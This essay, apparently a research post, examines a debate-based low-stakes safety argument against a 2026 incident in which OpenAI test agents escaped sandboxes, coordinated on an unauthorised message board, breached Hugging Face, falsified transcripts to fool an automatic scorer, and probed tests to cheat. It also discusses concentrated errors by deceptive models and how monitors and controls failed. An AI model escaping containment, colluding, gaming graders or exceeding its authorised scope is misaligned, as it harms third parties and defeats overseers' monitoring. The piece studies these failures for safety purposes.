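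A deceptive assistant would not spread its bad actions evenly. It could behave perfectly in 99 sessions and take 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth, and its average error rate would still be one in 1,000. The limit therefore has to hold within each session, which is stricter than requiring a good average across sessions. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that the assistant might interfere with the resets or, because every session runs the same model, coordinate across sessions without communicating.

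The sketch identifies three ways the assistant could do serious harm: sabotaging papers, hiding malicious code in its output, and escaping from the datacentre. It develops the argument only for sabotaged papers. For the other two, it largely assumes the environment is secure.

### Extending the argument to high stakes

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining after a catastrophe is too late. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to operate in high-stakes settings, but they think an early, carefully contained system could still do valuable alignment research in a low-stakes one. That research might help make later systems safe.

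One hope for applying the method directly to high stakes is to hold the debates before the assistant acts. The assistant would propose many possible actions, training would continue on those proposals, and it would take only an action that survived the debates. This might keep the error rate from drifting, but a single error that got through could still be catastrophic.

The other approach is to reuse the evidence from training. A method that can find the contexts in which a model holds back might also help developers build training data that closely resembles real use. Judges may also be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would be mostly harmless. Nobody has shown that judges have this advantage against a model that chooses its errors, and such a model would look for the severe errors that judges miss. Buhl and colleagues say they are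 far from confident in either hope.

### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 showed how much safety depends on the environment a model runs in. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep AI agents away from the internet and from each other. But agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

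The test conditions were unlike those of a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off to test its full abilities. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

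*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the others. Two of the investigators are staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied mostly the events of 7 to 13 July, so their findings do not establish why OpenAI failed to stop the agents earlier.

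OpenAI's records show several missed opportunities. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test run, but OpenAI acknowledges that its on-call staff said the run didn't need to be stopped. A system failure on 4 July led to a security response that incidentally erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

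The attack on Hugging Face's live systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not trigger the decisive alert until 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then shut down the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

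The breach undermined two of the debate proposal's assumptions. Agents in supposedly separate runs coordinated, and erasing their message board stopped them for only a few days. The breach was not a direct test of the proposal, however, because OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internal service that had internet access, whereas the proposed datacentre would have no outside connection.

Continued training also carries a risk. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the test environment, which became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Resetting a datacentre does not undo what training has taught a model. If the training signal rewards cheating, frequent retraining can increase the error rate it is supposed to control.

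Debate would also need an accurate record of what the assistant did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but a judge who relied on those records could have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### What the counts do and do not imply

There were other incidents besides the breach. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 runs. The next table gives the denominator for each count.

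| What the count covers | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used OpenAI's unauthorised message board | About 1,200 | Tens of thousands launched |
| Agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | Tens of thousands launched |
| Agents that quickly joined once the attack was under way | Over 90% | 533 active on the board |
| UK AI Security Institute runs with unsanctioned actions on the live internet | 10 | 122 runs |
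| Incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report | 44 | Total use unknown |

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, but over 90% of those active on the board at the time did. The average over all agents can therefore be low even when nearly every agent in a particular situation misbehaves. The 700 failures were also not independent, because the agents were copying and recruiting one another. Multiplying their individual failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance of a coordinated attack.

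The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 15%, but it applies only to more runs of the same kind. Ordinary tasks may give agents much less reason to break rules, and a commercial product may have safeguards that a test leaves out. But ordinary users often give agents internet access deliberately, and they run agents far more often than testers do. If the rate in ordinary use were 1,000 times lower, a million runs would still include about 80 with unsanctioned actions.

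The 44 incidents do not give a rate, because nobody has published the total number of tasks the agents performed. They do show that such behaviour occurred at more than one company and in more than one test. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so even a measured rate may be lower or higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### What OpenAI required afterwards

OpenAI first responded by tightening its controls and slowing its training. In August 2026, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. It also aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes when monitoring detected a serious concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, and if they could not, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring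 added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered.

These controls did not prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error, and that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a highly capable model is rewarded for the results of its actions. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star". They would cover the training itself, containment and monitoring.

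The journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the proposal, someone outside the main effort would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior reviewer could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI would also have to be ready to pause related runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidated the safety case.

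These guidelines combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, whereas the debate sketch relies on a limit on the model's error rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. A developer would need a further argument to show that either kind of use was low-stakes.

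OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The paper also concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access and that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone.

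By then OpenAI had built a central control that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported. This makes stopping a model much faster, but someone or something still has to notice the problem first. In the July breach, the agents went from one compromised worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. An order in the first hour could have prevented much of that, but the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests came about eight days after the attack began.

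On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said developers should show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged such scores are hard to compare between companies, and that the proposal did not settle who would enforce the limits. Anthropic had separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

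### Caught and corrected, or already high-stakes

A supporter of the low-stakes approach can point out that people recovered from all of this. OpenAI found the agents, shut them down, repaired its systems and changed its rules. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were pursuing lasting control. OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. On this view, the July incident was a damaging mistake of the kind that a low-stakes setting allows, and developers used it to make another less likely.

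This is hard to accept for the July tests because Hugging Face had disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew its models were involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The tests also harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

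The breach was reversible, so it does not prove that the setting was high-stakes in the strictest sense. But OpenAI did not know in advance how much harm its agents could do, because that depended on undiscovered software flaws. The values of ρ and k in Christiano's bound were therefore much larger than the design of the tests suggested. A developer who calls a setting low-stakes is claiming that its systems are secure and its staff can respond quickly, and the July tests show that such a claim can be wrong for weeks before anyone acts on it.

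The proposed offline datacentre would be much safer than the arrangement that failed, but less useful. Once a model leaves training, OpenAI's employees may give it access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI recognises the higher risk. The company then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring, because the model cannot do work that requires these systems while it is cut off from them.
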